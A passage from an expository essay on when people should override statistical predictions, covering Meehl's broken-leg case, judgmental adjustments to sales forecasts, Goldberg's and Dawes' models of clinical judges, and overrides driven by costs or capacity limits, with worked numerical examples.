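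| Share of broken legs | Model's accuracy in ordinary cases | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 80% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 95% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 80% | 7.9% |

People can therefore override the model much more freely when it is weak or when exceptions are common. The last row is relevant to Grove and Meehl's point that many kinds of rare fact can add up.

Getting better at spotting broken legs hardly helps. If the person in the first example caught all 100 of them, accuracy would rise by only 0.1 points, while halving the false alarms would raise it by about 1.5 points. People are unlikely to discover this from memory because, as Grove and Meehl observe, they dwell on the formula's mistakes that they could have prevented and neglect the correct predictions they would have spoiled. The person in the example could recall 189 successful overrides, although 99 of those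 succeeded by luck.

The calculation makes two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that all errors are equally bad. If a patient dies when a broken leg is missed, but only spends an unnecessary night in hospital after a false alarm, the overrides may well be worth making. In the example, they break even if correcting a broken-leg error is worth 3.3 times as much as avoiding an ordinary one. The second assumption is that the model is as accurate in the false-alarm cases as in other ordinary cases. If the person mostly doubts the model in cases where it is little better than chance, the false alarms add almost no net errors.

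### News of special events

The broken-leg argument is stronger in sales forecasting than in clinical diagnosis, because a planner can often learn the date of a promotion in advance, confirm it with the supermarket and look up what happened to sales during the last one.

Goodwin and Fildes (1999), in *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, studied whether seeing a statistical forecast made people more accurate at forecasting series with a regular pattern that events such as promotions occasionally interrupted. Lim and O'Connor (1996) also examined how people use information from outside a series. In these experiments, reliable news about coming events helped people to forecast. Edmundson, Lawrence and O'Connor (1988) and Sanders and Ritzman (1992) similarly found that people forecast more accurately when they knew the background to a series.

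But people who can use such news may still adjust forecasts badly. Goodwin (2000) summarises earlier research as showing that people made unnecessary changes to reliable statistical forecasts and ignored forecasts that would have been an ideal baseline for an adjustment. The soup planner would make the second mistake by estimating sales in a promotion month from scratch. If normal sales are 100 cases and the promotion adds 25, a planner who starts from a remembered figure of 90 will forecast 115 instead of 125, even after judging the promotion's effect correctly.

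A firm that evaluates all of a planner's adjustments together may therefore miss real knowledge, because unnecessary changes in ordinary months can cancel out the gains in promotion months. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, recommends adjusting only when there is important extra information outside the model. It advises against adjusting for a pattern the model seems to have missed, since people tend to read patterns into random variation. It also advises against small adjustments, which have tended to reduce accuracy. Large ones seem to be the most accurate, presumably because planners usually have better reasons for them. But a planner who has confirmed an extra order for five cases has a better reason to adjust than one who adds 50 on a hunch. In practice many firms adjust freely. Fildes and Goodwin, in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*,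 report excessive adjustment in four large companies.

### When Meehl's result applies

The results of the clinical and forecasting experiments can both be right, and Recht's analysis helps explain why. He argues that Meehl's result holds when the question has a short list of possible answers, a machine can read the data, the person and the formula have the same data, and the comparison scores them on their average performance over many cases. Under these conditions, he says, a statistical rule wins almost by definition.

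His proof sorts the cases into groups with identical recorded data, x. Nothing in the data distinguishes the members of a group, so each must receive the same prediction, p. Suppose the outcome occurs in a share q of the group, and let S(p, y) be the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y, with y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The group's average penalty is

q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0).

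The best p therefore depends only on q and on the choice of penalty. If the penalty is the squared difference between p and y, known as the Brier score, the best p is q, the observed frequency. A person with the same data can match this prediction but not improve on it. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that how predictions are scored determines the best way to make them.

The proof assumes that the person and the table have the same data, but someone who knows about the broken leg has a fact the table lacks. If the table had a column for legs, its best prediction would be 90 percent for Fridays when Professor Glotz's leg was sound and close to zero for Fridays when it was broken. The proof does not show that a table without that column has any advantage over someone who knows about the leg. It therefore applies well to Rorer and Goldberg's judges, who had the same profile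 as the formula, and poorly to a planner who has just heard about a promotion that is not in the model's data.

An average score still gives little weight to rare facts. Suppose a broken leg keeps the professor at home on 1 percent of Fridays, and he goes to the cinema on 90 percent of the others. Someone who changes the prediction from 0.9 to 0 whenever he has a broken leg lowers the average Brier score by 0.01 × 0.81, or 0.0081. If they also lower the prediction from 0.9 to 0.8 on every other Friday, for no good reason, the score rises by 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099, which more than cancels the improvement.

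The proof concerns the best possible rule in hindsight, whereas a working formula has to estimate q from past cases. Recht lists several ways this estimate can go wrong, including missing data, uninformative inputs and changes in the population. He notes that some medical risk scores stay in use unchanged for decades, although they become ineffective within years. A person may then know that the world no longer resembles the model's data, which affects every prediction.

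Bishop and Trout would be reluctant to accept this as grounds for an override. They discuss a guide for predicting violent reoffending that researchers developed mainly on violent psychiatric patients in Canada and that also proved reliable in other groups. If someone had to use the guide on violent criminals in India without testing it there first, Bishop and Trout would still trust it over unaided judgment. The person may feel sure that things are different in India, but has no sound theory of how, and no reason to think that human judgment would hold up better there than the formula.

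I find this convincing when people know only that something has changed, but much less so when they also know the effect. For example, a planner who learns that the firm's largest customer has closed half its shops can lower the forecast without a general theory of the soup market.

### Criteria for an informative intervention

The four premises and the ways they fail suggest five criteria for judging the reason behind an adjustment. The table applies these criteria to the soup forecast.

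| Criterion | A reason that meets it | A reason that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is specific to the case | "This supermarket will run a promotion from the 12th" | "Demand feels strong" |
| Someone else can check it | The buyer confirmed the dates by email | "I know how this customer thinks" |
| The person knew it before the outcome | The email arrived before the forecast | The planner added the explanation after seeing the sales |
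| The model's inputs do not contain it | The firm does not record promotions | "It's the cold season", when the model uses the date |
| The person can estimate its effect | Three similar promotions each added 20 to 30 cases | "A new advert must do something" |

Requiring a specific, checkable fact mainly guards against false alarms. A forecaster can feel that any case is unusual, but can point to an email about a promotion only if someone sent one. OTexts similarly recommends making forecasters document and justify their changes, because this makes it harder to override a forecast unnecessarily. The fact should be identified before the outcome is known, since almost any outcome is easy to explain afterwards. The estimate of the fact's effect should rest on past cases or well-supported theory, as with the hip cast, rather than just a good story.

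These criteria apply to the reason a person gives, so they can misjudge someone whose knowledge is hard to put into words. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse but be unable to say why. Her warning fails the test of specificity, but it could still be informative. Meehl's answer, which Recht quotes, was to count how often such a person is right when they say a case is different. An adjustment that fails these criteria is therefore unproven, but a good record of similar adjustments can make up for that.

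Even a fact that meets all five may not justify a different decision. Dawes introduced a cut-off, based on grades and test scores, for applicants to the graduate psychology programme at Oregon. He told his colleagues on the admissions committee that they would see only applicants above it, but secretly included any applicant below it who seemed to have a strength that grades and scores did not reflect. His colleagues didn't notice, and rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength. Nobody could observe how the applicants below the cut-off would have done on the course, so the result shows only that the committee would not have admitted them.

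### Double counting

The criterion that people most easily misapply is the one about the model's inputs. A fact can be missing from the records by name while the model already reflects much of its effect. The correct adjustment is

a* = E[Y | X, U] − m,

where E[Y | X, U] is the average outcome for cases with the same recorded inputs and the same private information. It equals the part of the fact's effect that the model's output does not already include, plus a correction for any other error the model makes on average in such cases.

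Suppose the soup firm sells 90 cases in a normal month and 130 in a promotion month, and one month in four has a promotion. The firm does not record promotions, so its model forecasts the overall average, 100, every month. When a promotion is coming, the planner adds the 40 extra cases it will sell and raises the forecast to 140. That is 10 too many, because past promotions have already raised the average by 10. The right adjustment is +30 in a promotion month and −10 in every other month. The absence of a promotion is also information the model lacks, though few planners would think to report it.

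The planner's adjustment improves the forecasts despite the mistake. The model alone has a mean squared error of 300. Adding 40 cases in promotion months and nothing in the others leaves every forecast 10 cases too high, which reduces the mean squared error to 100.

Double counting can do more harm when another input already reflects the missing fact. If supermarkets cut the price during a promotion, and the model uses the planned price, it may already forecast 130 cases. If that forecast is right, a planner who adds another 40 for the promotion makes it 40 cases too high. Likewise, a doctor may want to admit a patient with stomach bleeding because she looks pale. The form has no box for paleness, but paleness is often a sign of low haemoglobin, which the Glasgow-Blatchford score already includes.

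A correct adjustment can also become double counting when the model improves. Dawes and colleagues and Bishop and Trout both recommend building useful exceptions into the formula. If the soup firm follows this advice by adding a promotions calendar to its model, the planner's +30 is no longer needed. A planner who hasn't heard about the calendar will keep adding the 30.

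## Habit, noise and bias in adjustments

A planner who adds 30 cases every autumn, whatever the news, makes a change that anyone with the firm's sales records could predict. An analyst can separate changes like this from the rest by splitting each adjustment into two parts:

a = g(X) + r

Here g(X), the habit, is the person's average adjustment in cases with the same recorded inputs, X. The remainder, r, is an individual adjustment minus the habit, so it averages zero among cases with the same X.

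A habit isn't necessarily a mistake. If the model's autumn forecasts run 10 cases too low, a habit of adding 10 every autumn corrects them exactly, while a habit of adding 30 leaves them 20 too high. Bias is the gap between the habit and the model's average error in such cases:

b(X) = g(X) − E[e | X]

When the model is right on average for a given X, E[e | X] is zero and the whole habit is bias. Noise is the part of r unrelated to the outcome.

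The planner who double counted promotions shows how separating habit from the rest of an adjustment can help. The planner added 40 cases in the one month in four with a promotion and nothing in the others, an average adjustment of +10. Subtracting this average leaves +30 in promotion months and −10 in the rest, which are exactly the right adjustments. The habit therefore contained all of the planner's error and none of the new information. But a habit can be the average of responses to real events, as it was here, so a large g(X) does not prove that a person knows nothing.

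### Why only outcomes can identify the remainder

Let u be the part of the model's error that X cannot predict, u = e − E[e | X]. The mean squared error after the adjustment is then

average of b(X)² + Var(u) + Var(r) − 2 Cov(r, u).

Both r and u average zero at every X, so no term combines the habit with the remainder, and an analyst can judge the two separately. The habit helps if the average of b(X)² is smaller than the average of E[e | X]², the squared error from the model's own bias. The remainder helps if Cov(r, u) is more than half of Var(r), which is the earlier rule for β applied to r alone.

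Suppose the model forecasts sales of 100 cases for each of four autumn months with identical recorded inputs, and the planner adjusts the forecasts by +25, −5, +25 and −5. The habit is the average adjustment, +10, and the remainder alternates between +15 and −15. The table shows two possible sets of sales.

| Month | Adjustment (a) | Remainder (r) | Sales if the planner has news | Sales if the planner is guessing |
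|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +25 | +15 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | −5 | −15 | 80 | 120 |
| 3 | +25 | +15 | 120 | 80 |
| 4 | −5 | −15 | 80 | 80 |

The model alone has a mean squared error of 400 in both cases. The planner's adjustments reduce it to 125 in one and raise it to 725 in the other. The habit costs 100 in both, since the model is right on average. But no analysis of X and the adjustments can tell the informed planner from the guessing one, because these are the same in both cases. Only sales differ. (A real firm would need far more than four months, since a guesser can easily be right four times.)

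The analyst also has to estimate g, usually with a regression that gives each input a fixed weight and adds them up. If the planner uses the inputs in a more complicated way, part of the habit stays in r. If r predicts sales, the reason may then be a phone call or a good rule that the regression could not capture.

### Where uninformative changes come from

Some noise is human inconsistency. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, notes that clinicians judge the same case differently on different days because of boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction. Seifert, Siemsen and colleagues (2015), in *Effective Judgmental Forecasting in the Context of Fashion Products*, review experiments in which noisy data made judgments less consistent. Forecasters appeared to reproduce the noise of a series in their own forecasts. Brehmer (1978) tested whether the inconsistencies in such judgments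 followed a hidden nonlinear rule and found them unsystematic at every level of noise he tried.

People also react to noise as if it were a signal. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen observed in 2011 that forecasters of stable series moved their next forecast towards the latest result, a behaviour called "demand chasing", even when they had enough history to see that the errors were mostly random. Suppose sales vary randomly around 100 and the model always forecasts 100. A planner who adds half of last month's error to the next forecast raises the mean squared error by a quarter. Last month's sales are in X, so this adjustment is a habit, and an analyst could find it without waiting for outcomes.

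Stories make random movements look meaningful. Fildes and Goodwin repeat an example from Nassim Taleb. On a day in December 2003, after the capture of Saddam Hussein, the price of US Treasury bonds rose and then fell half an hour later, and Bloomberg News attributed both movements to the capture. The company forecasters Fildes and Goodwin studied gave similar explanations. They said customers had stocked up before one price increase because they expected it, and had not stocked up before another because interest rates were high. Either explanation might be true, but a forecaster who can explain any movement will always find a reason to adjust.

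Fildes and Goodwin suspect that forecasters made many small changes to show that they were still doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings tended to change more of the forecasts near the top of the agenda, because they later got tired and felt they had done enough. If so, a product's place on the agenda helps to predict its adjustment. That place is not in X, so its effect is part of the remainder, even though it presumably has nothing to do with sales.

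Other adjustments persist after they have failed. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016), in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, cite findings that forecasters confuse signal with noise (O'Connor, Remus and Griggs, 1993) and that people can continue with an action despite evidence that it is counterproductive (Lim and O'Connor, 1995). They looked for such persistence in a pharmaceutical company's records, using 25 months of sales, statistical forecasts and managers' final forecasts for 774 products, with more than 18,000 adjustments.

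The researchers called an adjustment a big loss if it more than doubled the size of the model's error. With a model forecast of 100 and sales of 110, this means a final forecast below 90 or above 130. About a quarter of all adjustments were big losses. In the month after a big loss, managers were more likely to adjust in the same direction again, for instance by raising a forecast after the last one had been far too high. The researchers had expected them to react to the error by adjusting in the opposite direction.

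| Previous month's adjustment | Next adjustment very large | Next adjustment a big loss | Accuracy of next forecast against the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big loss | 30% | 33% | 14.2% worse |
| Any other | 23% | 23% | 1.7% better |

"Very large" here means in the top quarter of adjustments, after allowing for how much each product's forecasts vary.

Petropoulos and colleagues concluded that managers were acting boldly on unreliable information, or misreading it, and ignoring the feedback. They rejected the more innocent explanation that managers feared running out of a drug more than having too much of it, because managers lowered forecasts in about 42 percent of cases, and a constant fear should produce steady, moderate increases rather than occasional huge ones. If managers had instead foreseen a real event but got the month wrong, the model should have missed badly when the event arrived,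 yet its errors after two big losses in a row were smaller than usual. A 1998 laboratory study by Remus, O'Connor and Griggs had found that incorrect information did not necessarily mislead forecasters, but its participants received rumours without the supporting arguments that circulate in a company.

The counts in the table pool all the products, so big losses could follow one another without anyone reacting to a loss. This would happen if some managers always adjust certain products heavily and the model forecasts those products well. The small model errors around the big losses fit this explanation too. The study therefore shows more clearly that bad adjustments cluster than that one causes the next.

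The adjustments after big losses still had some value. When the researchers halved them, the forecasts became 3.5 percent more accurate than the model's. If the adjustments had been pure noise, halving them would still have left the forecasts less accurate than the model's. The adjustments must therefore have been at least partly correlated with the model's error, because of real news or a useful habit, but managers had made them too large.

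Incentives and office politics also affect forecasts. Planners sometimes change a forecast to match a budget or a senior manager's target. Petropoulos and colleagues cite a field study from 2000 that cast doubt on whether accuracy was the forecasters' main objective, though a later survey found that it generally was. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research with data from a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain. It also reports that their discretion could do harm when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had misaligned incentives.

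This kind of pressure is easy to mistake for private information. A sales director's target is a specific fact that the planner learned before the outcome and the model does not have. The planner's response to it therefore goes into r, just as a response to a promotion would. A target that has no effect on sales is noise, even if the planner has sensible reasons for respecting it. But if the sales team works harder to reach the target, it may predict sales.

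### Models of judges

Goldberg applied the split to 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's profile on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, the questionnaire used in Rorer and Goldberg's experiment. Goldberg fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's ratings, using the 11 scores in the profile as inputs. This formula, a model of the judge, approximates how the psychologist weighs the scores on average and uses no information about the patients' actual diagnoses.

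Would the imitation predict the diagnoses better than the psychologist? It loses any valid use of the scores that a weighted sum cannot capture, but it also loses the bad days. Goldberg compared these effects with an equation that splits a judge's validity, meaning the correlation between the judge's ratings and the diagnoses:

validity = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

The term before the plus sign comes from the part of the ratings that the linear formula reproduces, and the term after it comes from the rest. The table defines the symbols and gives their values for a typical psychologist and for the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings.

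| Quantity | Meaning | Typical judge | Average of 29 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rₛ | How well a linear formula reproduces the ratings | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Rₑ | How well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| G | Correlation between the predictions of these two formulas | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| C | Correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Validity of the ratings | | 0.28 | 0.35 |
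| Validity of the model of the judge (G Rₑ) | | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the model of a typical psychologist's judgments was slightly more valid than the psychologist, and that the model was more valid for 26 of the 29 psychologists. Goldberg found the same result when he built the models on a small set of patients and tested them on new ones. On average, then, these psychologists became less accurate when they departed from their own usual weighting of the scores.

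For the typical judge, the remainder correlated only weakly with the diagnoses, at C √(1 − Rₑ²), or about 0.07, compared with 0.31 for the linear part. The best combination of the two would give the remainder less than a quarter of the linear part's weight, but in the psychologists' ratings it had more than four-fifths. Even with ideal weights, the remainder would have raised validity only from 0.31 to about 0.32.

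But the remainder was not all noise. Averaging 29 ratings cancels most of what is specific to one psychologist or one occasion, and the average rating still did slightly better than its own linear model (0.35 against 0.33). The psychologists must therefore have shared some valid way of judging that the linear model missed. They had only the 11 scores, so they cannot have been using private information about the patients. They were probably all reading the scores in a similar nonlinear way, for instance by treating one extreme score as more serious than two moderate ones.

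A model of a judge might work because it captures the judge's wisdom and removes the inconsistency. Dawes reports a test of this explanation, which he and Corrigan published in 1974. For each of several prediction tasks, they built 10,000 linear formulas whose weights were random, except that each input had to count in the right direction. The table gives the average correlation with the outcome for each method.

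| Prediction task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

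Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, or better, and equal weights did better still. Formulas with quite different weights often give similar answers. For example, if two inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, a total that counts the first one double has a correlation of 0.80 with a total that counts the second one double. In these tasks, applying weights consistently improved accuracy more than any subtlety in the judges' weights did. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which inputs matter and knowing in which direction each one counts, but bad at combining them.

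Dawes knew of only one published exception, in which judges beat models of their own judgments. In 1976 Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74 percent of the firms on average, while models fitted to their predictions were right about 72 percent, and 77 percent of the officers beat their own model. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very skewed distributions, so he rescaled them and fitted the models again. This time 72 percent of the models beat their officers. The officers' predictions were the same in both analyses, so much of what had looked like expertise missing from the first models was the result of a fault in their formula.

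### Managers' intuition

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, looked for business expertise in the part of a forecast where Goldberg had found mostly noise. They ran two regressions on the same inputs from a company's database, one to predict the outcome and one to predict the manager's forecast. They defined intuition as the part of the manager's forecast that the inputs did not explain, and checked whether it helped to predict the outcome. If the second regression predicts that a manager will forecast 110 cases for a month, and the manager forecasts 130, the intuition for that month is +20.

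Blattberg and Hoch studied five forecasting situations, and in all of them the model and the manager together predicted better than either alone. Combining them raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, by an average of 0.09 over the better of the two. This was a 16 percent improvement, which implies that the better one alone explained roughly 56 percent of the variation. They tested the formulas on new cases, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the gain.

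The managers' contribution was many times larger than that of Goldberg's psychologists. Adding the typical psychologist's remainder to the best linear formula for Goldberg's diagnoses would raise R² by about 0.005 (the square of 0.07), and adding the average remainder of all 29 psychologists would raise it by about 0.013.

The obvious explanation is that the managers had information the database lacked, whereas the psychologists had the same scores as the formula. Yaniv and Hogarth (1993), in *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction*, propose that the relative accuracy of people and models depends on how much contextual information there is and whether both have it. On this view, Goldberg's findings are consistent with Blattberg and Hoch's, since only the managers had much opportunity to use information the model lacked.

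Their method cannot prove it, though. Seifert and colleagues, who use a version of the method, acknowledge that it cannot precisely isolate a forecaster's skill from the deficiencies of the linear model. For example, a manager who knows that discounts work better in cold months will appear to have intuition when compared with an additive formula. Libby's study of loan officers illustrates the risk, because rescaling the inputs was enough to reverse the result.

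The same ambiguity affects Seifert and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 92 managers who sign and develop artists for record companies in Germany and the UK to predict where new singles would enter the Top 100. Each manager made 40 forecasts from profiles that covered radio play, reviews, promotion and any earlier hits. The managers were best at predicting what the linear formula missed when they had contextual information but the artist had no chart history. They could also listen to 30 seconds of each song, and a linear formula cannot use a recording. Some of their advantage may have come from hearing the music, and some from combining the information in the profiles more flexibly than a linear formula can. Researchers could separate the two by giving managers the same profiles without the recording, or by testing whether a more flexible formula predicts what the linear one missed.

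Blattberg and Hoch's equal weighting of model and manager works with either source. When the manager starts from the model's forecast, this weighting applies half of the adjustment. By the earlier rule, that reduces squared error whenever β is above 1/4.

### Habits that correct a poor model

Suppose the model in the four-month example is misspecified and forecasts 10 cases too few every autumn. The planner's adjustments and the remainders are the same as before, but sales are 10 cases higher in every month, so the habit of adding 10 now exactly corrects the model's bias.

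| Forecast | Mean squared error if the planner has news | Mean squared error if the planner is guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 500 | 500 |
| Model plus the habit | 400 | 400 |
| Model plus the whole adjustment | 25 | 625 |

The guessing planner's forecasts are worse than the model's, so a firm that compared only the final figures would dismiss the planner and lose a habit that improves every autumn forecast. The firm could instead add 10 to the model's autumn forecasts and stop asking the planner for adjustments.

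Such a habit fails the strict criterion for adding information because it depends only on X. This can seem unfair to someone who noticed a fault that the model's builders missed, and the history of Goldberg's data supports that complaint. He tested many nonlinear rules for telling psychosis from neurosis, and none did as well as a simple sum of five scores. In 1971 he checked whether 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians commonly used could predict what a linear formula missed. Only one was statistically significant, no more than expected by chance. Yet the psychologists' ratings contained some valid nonlinear judgment.

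*Nonlinear Models in Decision Making* (Ganzach, 1998) studied the psychologists' ratings instead of the textbook rules and found that the ratings depended partly on scatter, which measures how far apart a patient's scores are on a related group of scales. For example, two patients' scores for schizophrenia and mania might both average 70, with one patient scoring 70 on each and the other scoring 90 and 50. A formula that gives the two scales equal weight treats these patients alike, but the psychologists tended to rate the uneven profile as more psychotic. They had reason to do so, because a single strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis. High scatter among the neurotic scales similarly pointed towards neurosis.

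Ganzach tested whether adding the two scatter measures improved the five-score formula. When he fitted the formula to a separate group of 402 patients and tested it on the 861 that the psychologists had rated, adding the measures raised its correlation with the diagnoses from 0.44 to 0.46. When he swapped the groups, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.45. The second test is especially useful because the 29 psychologists had never rated the patients in it. Psychologists who gave more weight to scatter among the psychotic scales tended to have more accurate remainders, with a correlation of 0.57.

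The gains are small, and Ganzach is unsure whether they would appear in other fields. Still, they show that experts can follow a useful rule that years of statistical work have missed. Eleven scores can be combined in endless nonlinear formulas, and Ganzach used the ratings to choose which ones to try. So the psychologists' habit was useful to anyone using the old formula, just as the planner's habit is useful to the soup firm.

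Once someone has written the rule down, the argument for keeping the person to apply it disappears. A computer can calculate scatter from the same scores and will do so identically on every patient, while a psychologist applies the rule unevenly and mixes it with noise. In symbols, the firm or hospital replaces m with

m′ = m + g(X).

The person's adjustment to the new model's output is r = h − m′. If r predicts outcomes, the person is still useful for some other reason; otherwise, the new model is enough on its own. People may also find another rule to add to the model. Goldberg thought that where outcomes are available, people's proper role is to discover new inputs and better ways to combine them.

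Copying the whole habit is safe only if it matches the model's error. Ganzach found that the psychologists also followed another nonlinear rule, for combining the neurotic and psychotic scales, which had no counterpart in the diagnoses. An analyst who has outcome data can test each part of a habit and keep the parts that work. Goldberg designed his models of judges for settings without such data, such as a suicide prevention centre that only occasionally learns what happened to its callers. There, a formula that imitates an experienced psychologist will remove the effect of tiredness and distraction, but it will apply any of the psychologist's biases to every caller.

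## Adjustments that state constraints or aims

A planner might change a forecast of 130 cases to 110 because the factory cannot make more than 110 this month. Anyone who compares the 110 with what customers wanted to buy will count it as a bad adjustment, although the planner accepted the forecast.

Many overrides add information about which options are open or how much each result matters, though they may add none about the outcome, Y. A dispatcher shortens a delivery route because the law limits a driver's hours. A doctor sends a patient home despite a risk score that favours admission, because the ward is full. Another doctor admits a patient despite a score that favours discharge, because missing a serious bleed is much worse than wasting a bed for a night. A shop manager rejects the most profitable price for baby milk because the company has promised to keep it cheap, and nobody included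 that promise in the pricing software's objective.

### Why accuracy is the wrong score

Let c₁ be the cost of an unnecessary admission and c₂ the cost of sending home a patient who needed treatment. If the patient's chance of needing treatment is p, the reasoning from the umbrella example makes admission better when (1 − p)c₁ is less than pc₂, which means

p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

The risk threshold for admitting a patient depends on how bad each error is. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If failing to admit a patient who needs it is nine times as bad as an unnecessary admission, the threshold is 10 percent. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) uses the same kind of threshold for a judge who decides whether to jail or release a defendant.

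Suppose a score gives each of 100 patients a 20 percent chance of needing treatment, and the hospital's software recommends admission only above 50 percent. A doctor accepts the 20 percent estimate but admits all 100. The hospital can tell afterwards who needed treatment, whatever the doctor decided, and 20 did.

| | Follow the software (all go home) | Override it (admit all) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 80 | 20 |
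| Unnecessary admissions | 0 | 80 |
| Missed patients | 20 | 0 |
| Total cost if each error costs 1 | 20 | 80 |
| Total cost if a missed patient costs 9 | 180 | 80 |

The doctor's overrides reduced the number of correct decisions from 80 to 20, but they more than halved the harm when errors were weighted by how harmful the doctor considered them.

The doctor's decisions still don't show that the doctor knew anything about these patients that the score left out. A rule that admits everyone above 10 percent would have made the same 100 decisions. The doctor's decisions therefore have a marginal decision value of zero compared with the best use of the model's output under the same costs and constraints. The doctor did show that the software had the wrong threshold, which the hospital can correct once for all patients.

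The same benchmark applies when a ward runs out of beds. If the score recommends admission for ten patients and there are six beds, the doctor has to override four recommendations. If those four patients have the lowest scores, the shortage of beds explains every override. If the doctor turns away the patient with the third-highest score and admits the one with the eighth-highest, the swap implies a judgment about those two patients that an analyst can test.

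To score overrides this way, the hospital has to record several things at the time of the decision:

- the model's output, and the doctor's own estimate of the same risk
- the options that were open, such as the number of free beds
- the constraint or aim that ruled out the recommendation
- the relative cost of the two errors, as set by the hospital rather than by each doctor.

Of the data this analysis needs, hospitals are probably least likely to record the doctor's own estimate of the risk. When a doctor admits a patient whose predicted risk is 20 percent, the doctor may believe that the true risk is 60 percent, or may believe that 20 percent is high enough to justify admission. Outcomes can test the first belief, but counting correct predictions can't settle the second, which is a judgment about how to weigh a missed case against an unnecessary admission.

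### Personal costs and convenient reasons

A stated constraint can also be a plausible justification for a habit. A doctor who has always admitted anxious patients can cite the danger of a missed bleed every time. Colleagues will find this reason hard to dispute because it is true in general, but it may have played no part in the decision.

The person may also be protecting themselves. McLaughlin and Spiess model a decision-maker who faces an extra personal penalty for being wrong after departing from a recommendation. For example, a doctor who ignores a warning and harms a patient may face a lawsuit, and a manager who hires a poor worker despite an unfavorable test result will find the decision harder to defend. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than equal gains, has the same effect if people treat the recommended choice as their starting point.

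Let d₁ be the extra penalty for admitting a patient unnecessarily when the advice was to send them home, and d₂ the extra penalty for wrongly sending a patient home when the advice was to admit. The doctor's threshold then depends on the recommendation. In the table, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 9 as before, with d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 10.

| Recommendation | Threshold for admission | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | c₁ / (c₁ + c₂) | 10% |
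| Admit | c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + d₂) | 5% |
| Send home | (c₁ + d₁) / (c₁ + c₂ + d₁) | 25% |

Suppose the doctor examines a patient, considers the software's recommendation, and estimates the risk at 7 percent. Given the hospital's costs, the patient should go home, but the doctor admits the patient if the software recommends admission. The doctor estimates another patient's risk at 20 percent. That patient should stay, but the doctor sends them home if the software recommends it. In both cases, the doctor's private information does not affect the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this kind of deference can make a recommendation worse than no recommendation.

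A log of overrides is also misleading when people face personal consequences for overriding a recommendation. As those consequences get worse, people override only when they are almost certain, so nearly all the remaining overrides are correct. An analyst who sees a few excellent overrides might conclude that doctors seldom know more than the score, when they often know more and keep quiet.

This is a theory, and it explains only why people follow recommendations too much. Explaining why they resist recommendations requires a personal downside to following them. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that forecasters make small changes to show they are still doing their job. If so, the downside could be that a planner who never changes anything looks unnecessary.

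An experiment could detect either kind of pressure. The hospital could show every doctor the score and the official costs, and show a random half a recommendation calculated from these. A doctor who could do the same calculation would learn nothing new from the recommendation, so a difference between the groups would suggest that something besides information affected their decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study of bail decisions in which Albright isolated the effect of recommendations and found that they changed how judges weighed risks.

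### Checking a stated constraint

Three checks help to separate a real constraint from an excuse.

| Check | What supports "the ward was full" | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone write the constraint down beforehand? | The bed log shows no free beds at 9 p.m. | The doctor first mentions beds when asked to explain |
| Do people apply it consistently? | Other patients with similar scores also went elsewhere that night | The doctor admitted two lower-risk patients an hour later |
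| Would it bind in like cases, and stop when the constraint does? | The doctor admits such patients when beds are free | The doctor sends them home then too |

If someone adjusts a model's output because one kind of error is worse than the other, an analyst can check with arithmetic whether their decisions are consistent. A doctor who accepts a score of 20 percent and admits the patient must think a missed patient is at least 4 times as bad as an unnecessary admission, since (1 − 0.2)/0.2 = 4. If the same doctor accepts a score of 30 percent for another patient and sends that patient home, the ratio must be at most 2.3. No single ratio fits both decisions. Unless the stakes differed between the patients or the doctor was disputing one of the scores, the difference in how bad the errors are doesn't explain what the doctor did.

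An adjustment made out of habit is least likely to pass the third check. Suppose a doctor turns away 30 percent of recommended admissions on full days, always citing a lack of beds, and 28 percent on days with free beds. If the patients are otherwise similar, the shortage accounts for only about 2 of the 30 points. A habitual adjustment could easily pass the other two checks, because a hospital can write down a pointless rule and apply it consistently for years.

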